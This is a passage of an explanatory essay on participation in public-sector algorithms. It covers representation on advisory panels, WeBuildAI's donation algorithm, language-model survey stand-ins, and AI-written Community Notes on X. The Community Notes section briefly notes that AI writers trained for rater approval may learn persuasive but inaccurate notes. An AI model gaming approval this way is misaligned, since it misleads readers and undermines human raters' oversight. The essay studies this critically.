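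Oakland, California, is their partial success. Its surveillance ordinance requires the city council's approval before the police or another department acquires surveillance technology. The council must first consider the recommendation of a Privacy Advisory Commission, and may approve the technology only if its benefits outweigh its costs and civil rights are safeguarded. Pandey and Saxena identify four conditions that made the difference:

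- the law allowed for a binding refusal before any particular consultation began;
- the overseeing body was independent of the police;
- the police had to justify the technology;
- they had to report on its use every year.

Even so, the commission struggled. A lawsuit alleged that the police and the City Attorney's Office had withheld documents the commission had requested. The commission's nine members were volunteers with no full-time staff to pursue the matter.

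The Oakland case supports a narrower claim than the one Pandey and Saxena make. The commission can only make recommendations, and elected politicians hold the power to refuse. The commission is outside the police department but still part of city government. All four conditions came out of years of local campaigning, so three cases can't show whether the legal rules or the campaigners who won them made the difference. The paper compares participation as described in documents, and does not identify any technology that Oakland rejected because of the commission.

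Pandey and Saxena would consider their argument refuted by a single case in which co-design made a deployed public system accountable without outside legal authority. Amsterdam does not quite qualify. Its panel's main demand, to stop, became a shorter list of variables, much as they would predict. But the city published the demand, so the form of the record did not filter it out. The panel had no power to enforce it. The politician responsible for the project later ended it because of a concern the panel had raised. Participation without outside authority is therefore unreliable, but it can still contribute to a good decision.

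### The case for advisory participation

An agency can ask for advice next month, but a law like Oakland's may take years of campaigning. Advice also reaches the developers while the system is still easy to change. For example, Amsterdam's panel got age removed from the model before the city used the model on live applications.

There is also a democratic argument for leaving the final decision to elected politicians. A panel of current welfare recipients can't speak for everyone a system affects, and a veto would let it block something that would help people who aren't on the panel. Politicians have to weigh all these people's interests and can lose office over the result.

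If the Participation Council had been able to stop Smart Check in March 2022, the city would have avoided the pilot and much of the cost, but it might never have measured its caseworkers' bias. A veto over the algorithm alone is of little use to a panel that also distrusts the old process.

Advice carries more weight when the institution has to answer it in writing before going ahead, and when the panel can send it directly to the politicians who will decide. In Amsterdam, sending the advice directly to elected councillors would have given them a year to question the project before the pilot.

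### A ledger of what participation changed

Groups often can't find out what happened to their advice. Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, proposes a "participation ledger", a public-sector record that software can read and outsiders can audit. It would work as follows for a tool that draws proposed public spaces:

1. Residents notice that the drawings leave out continuous paths for wheelchairs. The ledger records their complaint, what use they consented to and how much they were paid.
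2. Developers change the tool and link the change to the complaint.
3. They write a repeatable test, consisting of a set of requests and a guide for scoring the drawings.
4. They run the test on every new version and record the results.
5. If a later version fails, an authorised community representative can issue a "capability voucher", a formal request to pause that function until the developers fix it.

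Residents can also earn credits, which an organisation may convert into payment, when a test they contributed catches a new fault.

Mushkani looked for this kind of information in the public documents of four participatory urban planning projects. Three explained how they recruited people, but only one gave the terms of payment. None fully documented which contributions led to which changes.

In Amsterdam, a ledger would have linked the panel's objection to using age with the removal of that variable. It would also have shown that no change was made in response to the demand to stop. Someone who read only that the city had "used the panel's feedback" would not know that it had acted on the objection but not the demand.

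Nobody has yet tested the ledger in a working public service. Its links show only what developers say they changed in response to a contribution, and the contribution may not be the real reason for the change. A voucher can pause a system only if the organisation running it has agreed to this in its own policy or a contract, so a ledger can't supply the outside authority that Pandey and Saxena want. They would also expect better records to make it easier to filter out unwelcome demands. Mushkani accepts that organisations may concentrate on filling in the fields, and that someone could use the entries to track or penalise people who dissent. Welfare recipients have particular reason to worry about this, because the office they criticise also decides their claims.

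## Who speaks for an affected group

The benefit recipients and interest-group representatives on Amsterdam's Participation Council could all say that they spoke for welfare applicants, but on different grounds. A representative can claim that:

- the group authorised her, for example by electing her, and can replace her;
- she resembles its members, because she lives in similar circumstances;
- she knows their situation, perhaps from years of helping them.

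Few people can claim to know an affected group's problems broadly, to resemble its members and to have their authority to speak. A debt adviser who has read 400 refusal letters may know more about an office's mistakes than any single claimant, but no claimant chose her, and she may never have lived on benefits. A claimant chosen by lot resembles the others but may know only her own case. The elected chair of a claimants' union has its members' authority, even if he has since found a well-paid job.

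A representative needs only knowledge to point out a fault, because other people can check whether the fault exists. But she needs the group's authority to accept slower payments in return for fewer wrongful investigations, because she is making a sacrifice on the group's behalf.

### Four ways to choose representatives

| Method | Who tends to be left out | To whom the representative answers |
|---|---|---|
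| Open invitation | People without spare time, internet access or any hope that it will help | Nobody |
| Election by a group or membership body | Non-members, and minorities among the members | The members, who can vote her out |
| Random selection | People who decline, and small groups | Nobody |
| Recruitment by the organisation that uses the system | Its critics, and people it has no contact with | In practice, the organisation that invited her |

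An open invitation is cheap and can bring in people the organiser would never have thought of, but it favours those with strong views. Online, it also attracts impostors, especially if participants are paid. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, gives the hypothetical example of someone who earns $30,000 a month by running five AI bots that each complete 200 surveys a day at $1 a survey. Mercer (2026) reports in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* that removing bogus respondents generally improves the data but that no single method does it reliably.

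Of the four methods, only election gives a representative authority to speak for the group, and that authority comes only from those who could vote. A tenants' union, for example, may include none of the applicants whom a landlord's screening software rejected, because they never became tenants.

Random selection stops both the organiser and the loudest volunteers from choosing who takes part, but people can still refuse. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 87 per cent of the panel members asked to complete a survey in February 2026 did so, but that the response rate was 3 per cent once people who had refused to join the panel or had since left it were counted. Pollsters can give more weight to the answers of groups that respond less often, such as young people, but they can't easily correct for something they haven't measured, such as a distrust of officials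 that makes people throw the invitation away.

An organisation can recruit its own panel quickly because it already knows many of the people it affects. It can also stop inviting anyone who causes trouble.

### Why a proportional panel misses a small group

Suppose 2 per cent of the people who use a benefit system bear most of the harm it does, because its software can't read their identity documents. The agency draws a panel of 50 users at random. On average, one of them will belong to the harmed group. The chance that none will is:

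(1 − 0.02)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

There is therefore a 36 per cent chance that nobody on the panel has had the problem, and a 37 per cent chance that exactly one person has. That person would have to explain it to the other 49. The agency would need a panel of 149 to be 95 per cent sure of including at least one member of the group. If members of the group were half as likely as other users to accept an invitation, the chance of having none on a panel of 50 would rise to about 60 per cent.

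The usual remedy is to reserve places for the group. Pollsters similarly include more people from a small group than its size would justify. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) explains that when Pew cut down one of its samples to save money, it kept every non-Hispanic Asian respondent and then adjusted the weights to match the population. A panel can likewise decide how many places a group gets separately from how much its votes count. The agency could give ten of its 50 places to people whose documents the software rejects, then decide how much weight their votes should have.

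Someone has to decide who belongs to the group. If people can simply declare themselves members, some may do so for the fee or the influence. If the agency relies on its own records, it may miss the people with the worst problem, who never got far enough to have a record. An established charity could choose, but that would give it power over who counts as affected.

It is often easier to define a representative's place by what has happened to someone than by who she is. If the place is for "anyone whose document the software has rejected", eligibility is fairly simple to check, and nobody has to disclose her nationality to a room of strangers. This definition still misses people who gave up before uploading anything, so the agency would have to look for them through advice centres.

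*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI models' values, counts a group as a legitimate stakeholder if a decision materially affects its welfare, rights, institutional role, expertise or accountability. This broad definition would include the caseworkers and their managers as well as the claimants, but it doesn't settle how much weight each should have.

### WeBuildAI and the food donations

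An early attempt to build affected people's views directly into an algorithm took place at 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit organisation in Pittsburgh. It passes surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries, and volunteers drive the food there. Employees called dispatchers chose the recipients by hand, often for convenience, and 20 per cent of the recipient organisations got 70 per cent of the donations. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) describe in *WeBuildAI* how they spent a year with staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations designing an algorithm to recommend where each donation should go. It worked as follows:

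1. Each participant made 40 to 50 choices between two imaginary recipients, which differed in travel time, local poverty, weeks since the last donation and other features. A program learned from these choices how much each feature mattered to that person.
2. Those who wanted to could also write their own scoring rules. They then compared the two models and chose the one that better represented their views. Ten of 15 chose the learned model and five chose their own rules.
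3. For each new donation, every participant's model ranked all the possible recipients.
4. The Borda rule combined the rankings. If there are m options, each model gives m − 1 points to its first choice, m − 2 to its second and so on down to 0, and the option with the most points wins.
5. A dispatcher saw the top 12 recipients, with an explanation for each, and made the final choice.

All but one of the participants thought that some groups' votes should count for more than others'. On average they gave 46 per cent of the voting power to 412 Food Rescue's staff, 24 per cent to recipient organisations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. There were three staff members and eight people from recipient organisations, so each staff member's model had about five times the weight of a model from a recipient organisation. Participants justified this by the staff's knowledge of the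 whole operation, but it left the largest share of the vote with the institution that already held power, although the exercise was meant to share it.

The people who eat the food had no votes, because 412 Food Rescue recruited participants by e-mailing its own contacts and had no contact details for the pantries' clients. Lee and colleagues add that clients generally knew nothing about how the food reached them, and that pantry staff who "know and serve" them could represent their interests. It is reasonable to think staff know enough to do this on questions of transport, but they are less likely to know which clients have no oven, or who stopped coming because the queue was too long. All but one of the participants were white, which Lee and colleagues attribute to relying on volunteers, and they planned to recruit more people from minorities next.

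Boulder Food Rescue, a similar organisation in Colorado, went further. According to its *BFR Participation Framework* (2019), the research behind the framework included some of its clients as well as people who had trouble getting food but received none from the organisation. An organisation can't reach this second group through a contact list.

All the participants said that including several groups made the algorithm and the organisation seem fairer and more trustworthy, and almost all were glad that a dispatcher still made the final decision. But one volunteer discovered that the staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, the factors that mattered most to her. She still considered the algorithm fair but trusted the organisation less, which is arguably a success because she now understood it more accurately.

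The staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but learned that many did not. "I think you end up hearing from the people who care," one of them said.

The method of asking also affected the answers. One employee favoured short journeys when she compared pairs of recipients, because they reminded her of her daily work, but favoured poorer areas when she wrote general rules. It isn't obvious which was her real view. She chose the model based on her comparisons.

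Lee and colleagues then ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations, in a simulation that included only some of the practical constraints dispatchers faced. The half of recipient organisations that received least would have got about 20 per cent of the donations, compared with 5 per cent under the dispatchers. The median journey would have fallen from 6.15 to 5.5 miles, and more food would have gone to poorer areas.

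### Majority rule, vetoes and recorded dissent

In another invented example, a panel of ten has to decide how claimants should prove their identity. The options are an app alone, an app with a telephone helpline, and paper forms. Six members rank the app alone first, the app with a helpline second and paper third. The other four can't use the app, so they rank the app with a helpline first, paper second and the app alone third.

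Under majority rule, the app alone wins by six votes to four. Under the Borda rule it gets 12 points, the helpline gets 14 and paper gets 4, so the helpline wins. Ranking helps here because it takes into account that the helpline is nobody's last choice. But with these preferences, the helpline wins only if more than a third of the panel can't use the app, so a group of 2 per cent loses under either rule.

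A veto protects a group of any size, which is the main argument for giving one to those who stand to be harmed most. But it also makes membership of the group much more contentious, and it favours the existing arrangement, which may be harming someone else. A narrower veto would reduce the second problem. The four members could be allowed to block any option that leaves them without a way to prove their identity, but not to block the app for everyone else.

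If the panel is deciding how to spend money, it can divide the money. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a voting procedure, designed with citizens, in which each participant has a virtual budget to spend on projects and gets a receipt showing where it went. The procedure builds on the Method of Equal Shares, under which a tenth of the voters can fund projects worth about a tenth of the money even if everyone else dislikes them. The panel can't divide a decision on whether to switch on an algorithm. Another approach is bridging, which favours options approved by people who usually disagree with each other.

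Recording dissent is the easiest protection to provide and the weakest, because the majority still gets its way. It is most useful when the minority makes a prediction that someone can check. If the four members write that a third of blind claimants will abandon the app, auditors can count how many did, and the panel has grounds to reopen the decision if the prediction was right. A report with only the agreed recommendation leaves this prediction out. Bao and colleagues make a similar complaint about AI training data, saying that developers often filter out the examples on which people disagree, which are the ones that reveal a conflict of values.

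### Language models as stand-ins for affected people

An organisation that finds consulting affected people too slow may be tempted to ask a language model what they would say. The model usually receives a profile, such as a 34-year-old woman with two children and a low income, and answers as that person. A more elaborate version, the digital twin, imitates a real person based on their earlier answers.

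*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) cites an encouraging early study that built digital twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. The twins predicted people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people repeated their own answers later. However, the data are not public, and the questions were well known and may have been in the model's training data.

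Peng and colleagues therefore ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, comparing people with simulated twins built from their answers to more than 500 questions. The correlation between a person's answer and their twin's averaged only about 0.2. On a scale where a perfect match scores 1 and random answers scored 0.629, the twins scored 0.748. Simulated people built from 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, so the hundreds of personal answers added almost nothing on this measure, although they did improve the correlation. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. By the study's rough estimate, the twins' average answer was about as accurate as the average from ten real people, which an office could get by phoning ten claimants.

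A newer model did not solve the problem. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Pew Research Center, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to create twins of people who had answered three Pew surveys. Across nearly 300 questions, the twins' results were wrong by 12 percentage points on average, and they often made a common view look almost universal.

| Group and answer | Real people | AI stand-ins |
|---|---|---|
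| Hispanic adults at least somewhat likely to follow the World Cup | 43% | 97% |
| Republicans and those who lean Republican with a favourable view of Israel | 58% | 95% |
| Democrats and those who lean Democratic who think billionaires are bad for the country | 45% | 86% |
| Adults who think abortion should be illegal in all cases | 11% | 0% |
| Adults who can say what the First Amendment guarantees | 52% | 98% |

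Nearly half of the questions had at least one answer that no AI stand-in chose. The average error was 12.5 points for white adults and 15.1 for Black adults. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) likewise found that no language model predicted individuals' answers better than the best simple baseline, and that larger models did not fix this.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, give two reasons to expect such errors. Much of the text about a group comes from people outside it, and training rewards a model for giving the most likely answer, which hides the variety within the group. They also compared models' answers with those of 3,200 people across 16 identities. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) notes that they tested partial remedies, such as giving the model a name that suggests an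 identity instead of a label.

Several of these faults are especially damaging when stand-ins judge how an AI system treats people. Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than the people they imitated, and that the twins were less accurate for people with lower incomes and less education. The First Amendment result suggests that a stand-in would also judge an award letter poorly, because it would understand a sentence that confuses half of the claimants.

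Simulated stand-ins can also miss changes in opinion. According to Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026), approval of President Trump among real respondents fell from 37 to 34 per cent between January and April 2026, while approval among the simulated twins was 46 per cent both times. An agency that relied on simulated responses might not notice that a software update had started to cause harm. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) warns that a fairness audit based on simulated respondents could certify a biased system as fair, because the simulated answers contain demographic biases.

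Better models may reduce these errors, but an agency would still have to check the simulated answers against real ones. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) argues that each method and each use needs its own check. Simulation therefore saves the least for groups that little is known about, where an agency most needs help. It would be safer to have a model suggest objections that the agency then puts to real claimants.

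Even a perfectly accurate stand-in would lack authority, because nobody in the group appointed it. The models at 412 Food Rescue differed in this respect because each was based on one person's choices, and the people who completed the process had inspected two models and picked one. But eight participants left after the early sessions, and their models stayed in the final algorithm. A model that votes on someone's behalf should expire after a set time, or that person should at least be able to withdraw it.

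### Unpaid work and repeated consultation

Eight participants left 412 Food Rescue's project early because their schedules or jobs had changed. The full process took four or five sessions over a year and paid $10 an hour. People with unpredictable shifts or small children would find this hard to manage, and they are often the people an agency most wants to hear from.

Consultation places a heavier burden on members of small groups. If 2 per cent of users have a particular disability and every agency reserves places for them, the agencies will keep inviting the same few people. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns of "participation fatigue" when repeated consultations lead to no tangible result. If people stop taking part for this reason, an agency that counts only complaints may assume they are satisfied.

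Paying participants is the most obvious remedy, and it need not cost much. Paying 15 people €25 an hour for ten two-hour meetings would cost €7,500, or 1.5 per cent of what Amsterdam estimated it had spent on Smart Check. An agency that pays benefit recipients must also ensure that the money doesn't reduce their benefits. Large rewards for anyone who signs up attract fraud, but the risk is lower when the organiser chooses whom to invite and limits how often they take part. Pew's panel members complete fewer than two surveys a month and receive an average of $11 for each, so a cheat would earn less than about $22 a month.

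*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests giving people who contribute small models to a larger system a share of the proceeds, in proportion to how much each model improves the results. This could reward contributors fairly if the measure of improvement were fair. But if improvement were measured by average accuracy, someone whose model prevented serious harm to 2 per cent of users might earn very little.

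Agencies can also ask less of people. They can share what a group has already told another department, pay for childcare and travel, and report what changed before they ask again. Some groups would rather spend the time on a tool of their own. *Power to the People?* (2022) mentions Turkopticon, which lets workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, support one another and assess their employers.

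If the organisation under review pays panel members, one who needs the fee may hesitate to criticise it. An ombudsman or an independent fund could pay her instead, and could also decide whether to invite her back.

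## Community Notes, where AI systems write and people rate

On the social network X, no panel or official decides which posts need correcting. In a programme called Community Notes, which began as a pilot in January 2021, volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate them. Since September 2025 AI systems have also been able to write notes, but only people can rate them. The process runs as follows:

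1. Someone posts a claim.
2. Other users suggest that it may be misleading, by requesting a note or by asking X's chatbot, Grok, whether it is true.
3. An AI system or a volunteer writes a note. Volunteers can write one on any post without waiting for a request.
4. Volunteers rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful.
5. An algorithm combines the ratings. It classes the note as helpful, which makes it visible to everyone under the post, as not helpful, or as needing more ratings.

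Social Media Today's *X Tests Collaborative AI-Powered Community Notes* describes a variant in which an AI system drafts a note when a user asks for one, and volunteers improve it through ratings and suggestions.

### How the bridging algorithm works

The algorithm uses bridging, so it favours notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give its core formula, which predicts how user u will rate note n:

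predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ·fₙ

A rating counts as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The terms are:

- μ, how favourably people rate notes in general;
- iᵤ, how much more generous or harsh this user is than others;
- fᵤ and fₙ, the viewpoints of the user and the note, whose product raises the prediction when they match and lowers it when they clash;
- iₙ, the approval that is left once generosity and viewpoint have explained as much as they can.

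The last term is the note's helpfulness score. The algorithm estimates viewpoints from past ratings, without political labels. In practice, negative values correspond to left-leaning raters and positive values to right-leaning ones.

X has traditionally required a score of about 0.40 before it shows a note, although it applies other tests and often revises its rules. Suppose μ is 0.3, and 90 left-leaning people (fᵤ = −1) and 10 right-leaning people (fᵤ = 1) rate each of two notes. They are all equally generous, so iᵤ is 0.

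| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | 90% | 80% |
| Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | 10% | 80% |
| All raters who find it helpful | 82% | 80% |
| Note's viewpoint (fₙ) | −0.4 | 0 |
| Helpfulness score (iₙ) | 0.2 | 0.5 |

For note A, the formula gives 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.9 for the left and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.1 for the right. For note B, it gives 0.8 for both. Note A would narrowly win a simple vote, but only note B passes the threshold.

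In this example, approval on the two sides has to average 70 per cent. A note that everyone on the left liked could pass with 40 per cent approval on the right. X has a separate filter that holds back notes whose early ratings are sharply polarised.

The real algorithm estimates all the terms together and pulls scores towards zero when there are few ratings. A note generally needs at least ten ratings before X shows it and at least five before the algorithm can class it as not helpful (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*).

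AI writers face extra rules. A new AI writer must first submit 50 trial notes, almost all with working links and free of abuse, and pass an automated check that the notes address the post's claim without giving opinions. After that, its daily quota depends mainly on its hit rate, which is the number of helpful notes minus unhelpful ones, divided by all its notes that count. A hit rate of 10 per cent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 per cent allows the maximum of 500.

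### A field test with the same posts

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. One language model searched the web and X for evidence, and another decided whether a post needed a note and wrote it. The second model declined to write notes on about 36 per cent of posts, usually because people were unlikely to see them as misleading. The AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and volunteers wrote 1,332 notes on the same set of posts. In all, 42,521 people gave these notes 108,169 ratings.

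X showed 18.0 per cent of the volunteers' notes and 13.1 per cent of the AI writer's, but the AI writer was at a disadvantage. It could work on a post only after enough users had flagged it, and on posts with both kinds of note, volunteers had written two-thirds of theirs before the AI note appeared. Human notes also received more ratings, with a median of 51 compared with 22 for AI notes, and the algorithm marks down notes with few ratings.

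Li and Bakker therefore compared individual ratings, which don't depend on how many other ratings a note receives. They grouped raters by the viewpoint X's algorithm had estimated for them.

| Raters | AI notes: average share of helpful ratings | Human notes: average share of helpful ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

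AI notes did better with all three groups, but their advantage was only half as large on the right as on the left. Li and Bakker also fitted a curve to individual ratings. For a rater with viewpoint f, it puts the AI notes' advantage at:

0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²

The AI notes' advantage falls to zero at about −1.0 on the left and 0.55 on the right. If the curve is accurate that far from the centre, strongly right-leaning raters preferred the human notes.

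To make exposure more equal, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes then averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. When the same person rated both kinds of note on a post, 71 per cent of comparisons were ties, 15.8 per cent favoured the AI note and 13.2 per cent favoured the human one. When the two kinds of note appeared within an hour of each other, X showed them about equally often.

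By the raters' standard, this AI writer was at least as good as the volunteers but not dramatically better. The result applies to one system, which its developers had spent a month refining.

### Why R Street found a larger advantage

*AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the R Street Institute, an American think tank, is much more favourable to AI writers. It covers 24 of them from September 2025 to March 2026, with 31,464 AI notes and 392,451 human ones. X showed AI notes about twice as often as human ones.

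| Comparison | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker, same set of posts | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Li and Bakker, notes written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |
| Purnell, all posts | 18.0% | 8.9% |

Much of the disagreement probably arises because the notes covered different posts. Volunteers write about any post, including many cryptocurrency scams, while AI writers receive posts that other users have already questioned. On the posts in Li and Bakker's study, volunteers succeeded 18.0 per cent of the time, the same rate Purnell found for AI writers. X also restricts AI writers whose notes do badly, so those writers add little to the average. Purnell's figures are good evidence that AI writers supply useful notes, but they don't show that people would write worse notes on the same posts.

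Purnell also calculates a "verdict success rate", the share of notes classed as helpful among those classed as helpful or not helpful. It was 88.8 per cent for AI notes and 68.5 per cent for human notes, but only about a fifth of AI notes and an eighth of human notes had received either verdict. The measure leaves out notes with too few ratings and notes that X's polarisation filter blocked, so a note that pleased only one side may not count as a failure.

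Purnell projects from these rates that 6,193 more AI notes would appear if volunteers rated the 7,040 they had largely ignored. This assumes that the ignored notes are as good as the rated ones, which is another case of the selective-labels problem. Volunteers may have skipped some notes because they did not seem worth rating.

CJR's earlier analysis, *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), reports that among rated notes, people seemed to find AI notes helpful as often as human ones. It covered eight AI accounts in their first two months, and results differed considerably between them. Purnell's averages also combine widely varying results. The seven busiest AI writers all had verdict success rates above 86 per cent, but two smaller ones had rates of 32 and 46 per cent.

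Purnell agrees with Li and Bakker that AI writers are bad at judging whether a post needs a note. Half of the people who rated an AI note unhelpful said that the post hadn't needed one. In one case, an AI writer correctly identified the origin of a character in a meme, but the post was a joke. Purnell estimates that volunteers spent 6,900 hours on AI notes they considered unnecessary.

### From a few notes to half of them

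AI writers submitted 93 notes in September 2025 and 8,109 in February 2026, about a tenth of that month's total. One of them was the most prolific contributor by November 2025, but Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, judged that AI writers were not yet replacing people. The news outlet Indicator reported that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 per cent of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. It described the people behind them as hobbyists and researchers.

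The largest operator is the company that runs X. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes there, report that the company's AI system, the Community Writer, wrote 52 per cent of the notes shown in June 2026. It operates through several accounts and uses the same public interface and quotas as outside developers.

AI notes appear to have begun displacing some human ones, although Miller and colleagues describe them as additional. The number of notes shown each day rose by 86 per cent between the start of September 2025 and 20 September 2026. If the number of human notes had stayed level, AI writers would account for 46 per cent of the new total (0.86 ÷ 1.86). The Community Writer alone wrote 52 per cent in June. If its share was the same in September, X was showing at least 11 per cent fewer human notes than a year earlier. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different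 months.

The decline may have started only recently, because Purnell found that in early 2026 volunteers were still submitting about as many notes as before. Volunteers may also still be writing as many notes while X shows fewer of them.

In June, 42 per cent of posts with a visible note had no human proposal. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that volunteers saw the AI note and were satisfied with it. Some volunteers may instead never have seen the post, or may have stopped writing because an AI system usually proposed a note first. When both the Community Writer and someone else proposed a note on a post, the Community Writer was first 60 per cent of the time. Volunteers still matter, since 30 per cent of posts with a visible note had no AI proposal.

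### What raters control

Li and colleagues, who include X staff, argue that trust in a note depends on who evaluates it rather than who drafts it. On this view, people keep their authority however many notes AI systems write, as long as only people decide which notes appear.

Raters can judge only the notes that reach them, and the Community Writer makes many decisions before that. The largest feed that X offers to AI writers contained 682,889 posts over four weeks in June.

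| Stage in the Community Writer's process | Posts remaining |
|---|---|
| In the feed | 682,889 |
| A model predicts that a note could succeed | 116,649 |
| The AI system drafts a note | 76,787 |
| The draft passes automated checks and goes to raters | 8,981 |
| Raters find it helpful and X shows it | 946 |

The people who rated these notes had real power, because they approved notes on only about one post in ten. But software had already removed almost 99 per cent of the posts. The first filter alone dropped about a quarter of the posts in the feed that later received a successful note from a volunteer. Volunteers can write about any post, so they could correct the software's omissions, but this protection will weaken if they stop writing.

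After rating begins, another model checks new ratings every minute and deletes notes that it predicts will fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but a note that the first few raters dislike may never reach others who would have found it helpful.

Raters can block AI notes but have little control over which ones they are offered. The company writes about half of the visible notes, trains its AI system on what raters liked, and sets the rules for scoring. It has published the ratings and the code for the scoring algorithm and the Community Writer, so outsiders can check much of what it does.

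Even the raters' veto doesn't always stop a false note from spreading. In October 2025 an AI writer proposed a note claiming that a video of crowds at a protest in Boston was from 2017. Raters never approved the note, which was wrong, but CJR reports that screenshots of it spread and led to a since-deleted post by Senator Ted Cruz. The AI writer later corrected itself. In other cases the veto worked. Raters rejected a note that said Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021, written by an AI system that apparently lacked information about his second term.

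### Few raters and departing volunteers

A note can go public with about ten ratings. Yet about 87 per cent of notes never get a verdict, according to *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, a first-hand account by an election researcher who runs an AI writer. In June 2026, 54 per cent of the notes still waiting had fewer than ten ratings. The rest had enough ratings, but their raters didn't agree enough.

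Rating is also slow. In Purnell's data, notes that reached a verdict typically took about six hours to do so, whether a person or an AI system wrote them. Faster drafting doesn't shorten that time, and posts often do most of their damage early. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) warns that notes may arrive too late to have a decisive effect on the spread of misinformation.

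Li and colleagues acknowledge that AI writers could overwhelm raters with new notes. So far, AI writers have used raters' time relatively efficiently. Purnell counts 304 ratings for each AI note shown and 908 for each human note shown. The Community Writer received only 22 per cent of all ratings in June, partly because it avoids posts that few people will see and deletes unpromising notes early.

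A more serious risk is that people leave. Indicator found that only 29 per cent of those who started writing notes in the first half of 2023 were still active two years later. The others left before AI writers arrived, so AI can't have caused that loss. The work was also already unevenly shared in 2024, when the top 1 per cent of authors wrote almost a third of all helpful notes.

Those figures concern writers, and raters may behave differently. Miller and colleagues hope that volunteers will stay if more of their ratings lead to a visible note. In June, 29 per cent of ratings on the Community Writer's notes led to one, compared with 17 per cent for the notes of the best human writers. But the researchers did not measure whether this kept anyone in the programme. People who joined to write corrections may not want to spend as much time rating corrections written by AI.

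Li and colleagues suggest using AI to help the remaining raters, for example by having one system attack a note and another defend it. This might expose a misused source that a hurried rater would miss. It would also give AI systems influence over the one step the designers reserve for people, and raters who read the arguments first would no longer judge the note independently.

### Helpful notes and true notes

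Raters decide whether a note is helpful, and a false note can seem helpful if it is clear, polite and full of links. Li and colleagues concede that AI systems trained to win approval may learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes. X trained one of the Community Writer's models on earlier notes and ratings. This training can remove faults that raters notice, such as an argumentative tone, but it does little to prevent errors they overlook.

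The reasons raters give make this concern more plausible. In Li and Bakker's study, raters were more likely to praise AI notes for good sources and less likely to call them biased. They were about equally likely to mark AI and human notes as incorrect, and Purnell found the same. The AI notes' advantage thus seems to come from sourcing and tone rather than fewer factual errors.

Good evidence shows that some human notes are accurate. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98 per cent of 205 notes about COVID-19 to be accurate. But that study predates AI writers and covers a subject with plenty of authoritative sources. Li and Bakker, Purnell, and Miller and colleagues all measure success by ratings, so their results do not show how many visible AI notes are true. X could find out by paying independent fact-checkers to examine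 a random sample of AI and human notes each month, including some that raters rejected.

Such a sample would also show how often true notes fail. The election researcher submitted a note on a false claim about the politician James Talarico, which received five ratings. People had proposed more than a hundred notes on the most prominent posts that repeated the claim, and only about 2 per cent had succeeded when the researcher checked. The same account cites a July study in *Science Advances* of 1.9 million notes in 13 countries, which found that the consensus algorithm made it hard for corrections on polarising subjects to surface.

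AI writers may do better than people on these subjects. Purnell found that X showed 15.8 per cent of AI notes about politics and 5.7 per cent of human ones, though the AI and human notes were again on different posts. But the quota discourages AI writers from specialising in politics. The researcher's bot began writing about health as well because it had to produce more notes. Its notes on harmless questions, such as the causes of body odour, did well, while its notes saying that COVID vaccines are safe got a very negative response.

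AI writers also depend on people to establish the facts. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, so the researcher's bot often can't correct a rumour until a journalist or professional fact-checker has investigated it and published what an election official already knows.

### The people a post is about

Bridging ensures that the people who approve a note hold a range of political opinions, but not that any of them belong to the group the post harms. Raters are volunteers whom no affected group has chosen, and the algorithm distinguishes them mainly by how far left or right they lean.

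Suppose a post falsely claims that the residents of a refugee hostel started a disease outbreak. A note corrects the claim by citing health officials, who found no outbreak, and links to a report that includes the hostel's address. Raters on the left and the right approve the note because it is accurate and neutral. The residents might have asked for a different source, since the link shows hostile readers where they live. They could join the programme and rate the note, but a few dozen residents would have little influence under a rule based on agreement between left and right.

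If raters reject a true note, the residents have no right to a correction. They can request another note, but a post enters the feeds with the most promising posts only if several users request a note on it. The Community Writer also avoids posts that are unlikely to attract ten ratings. A false post about one family in a small town may reach only a few hundred people, but those people may include the family's neighbours, employer and landlord.

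## Laws and bodies that give review its force

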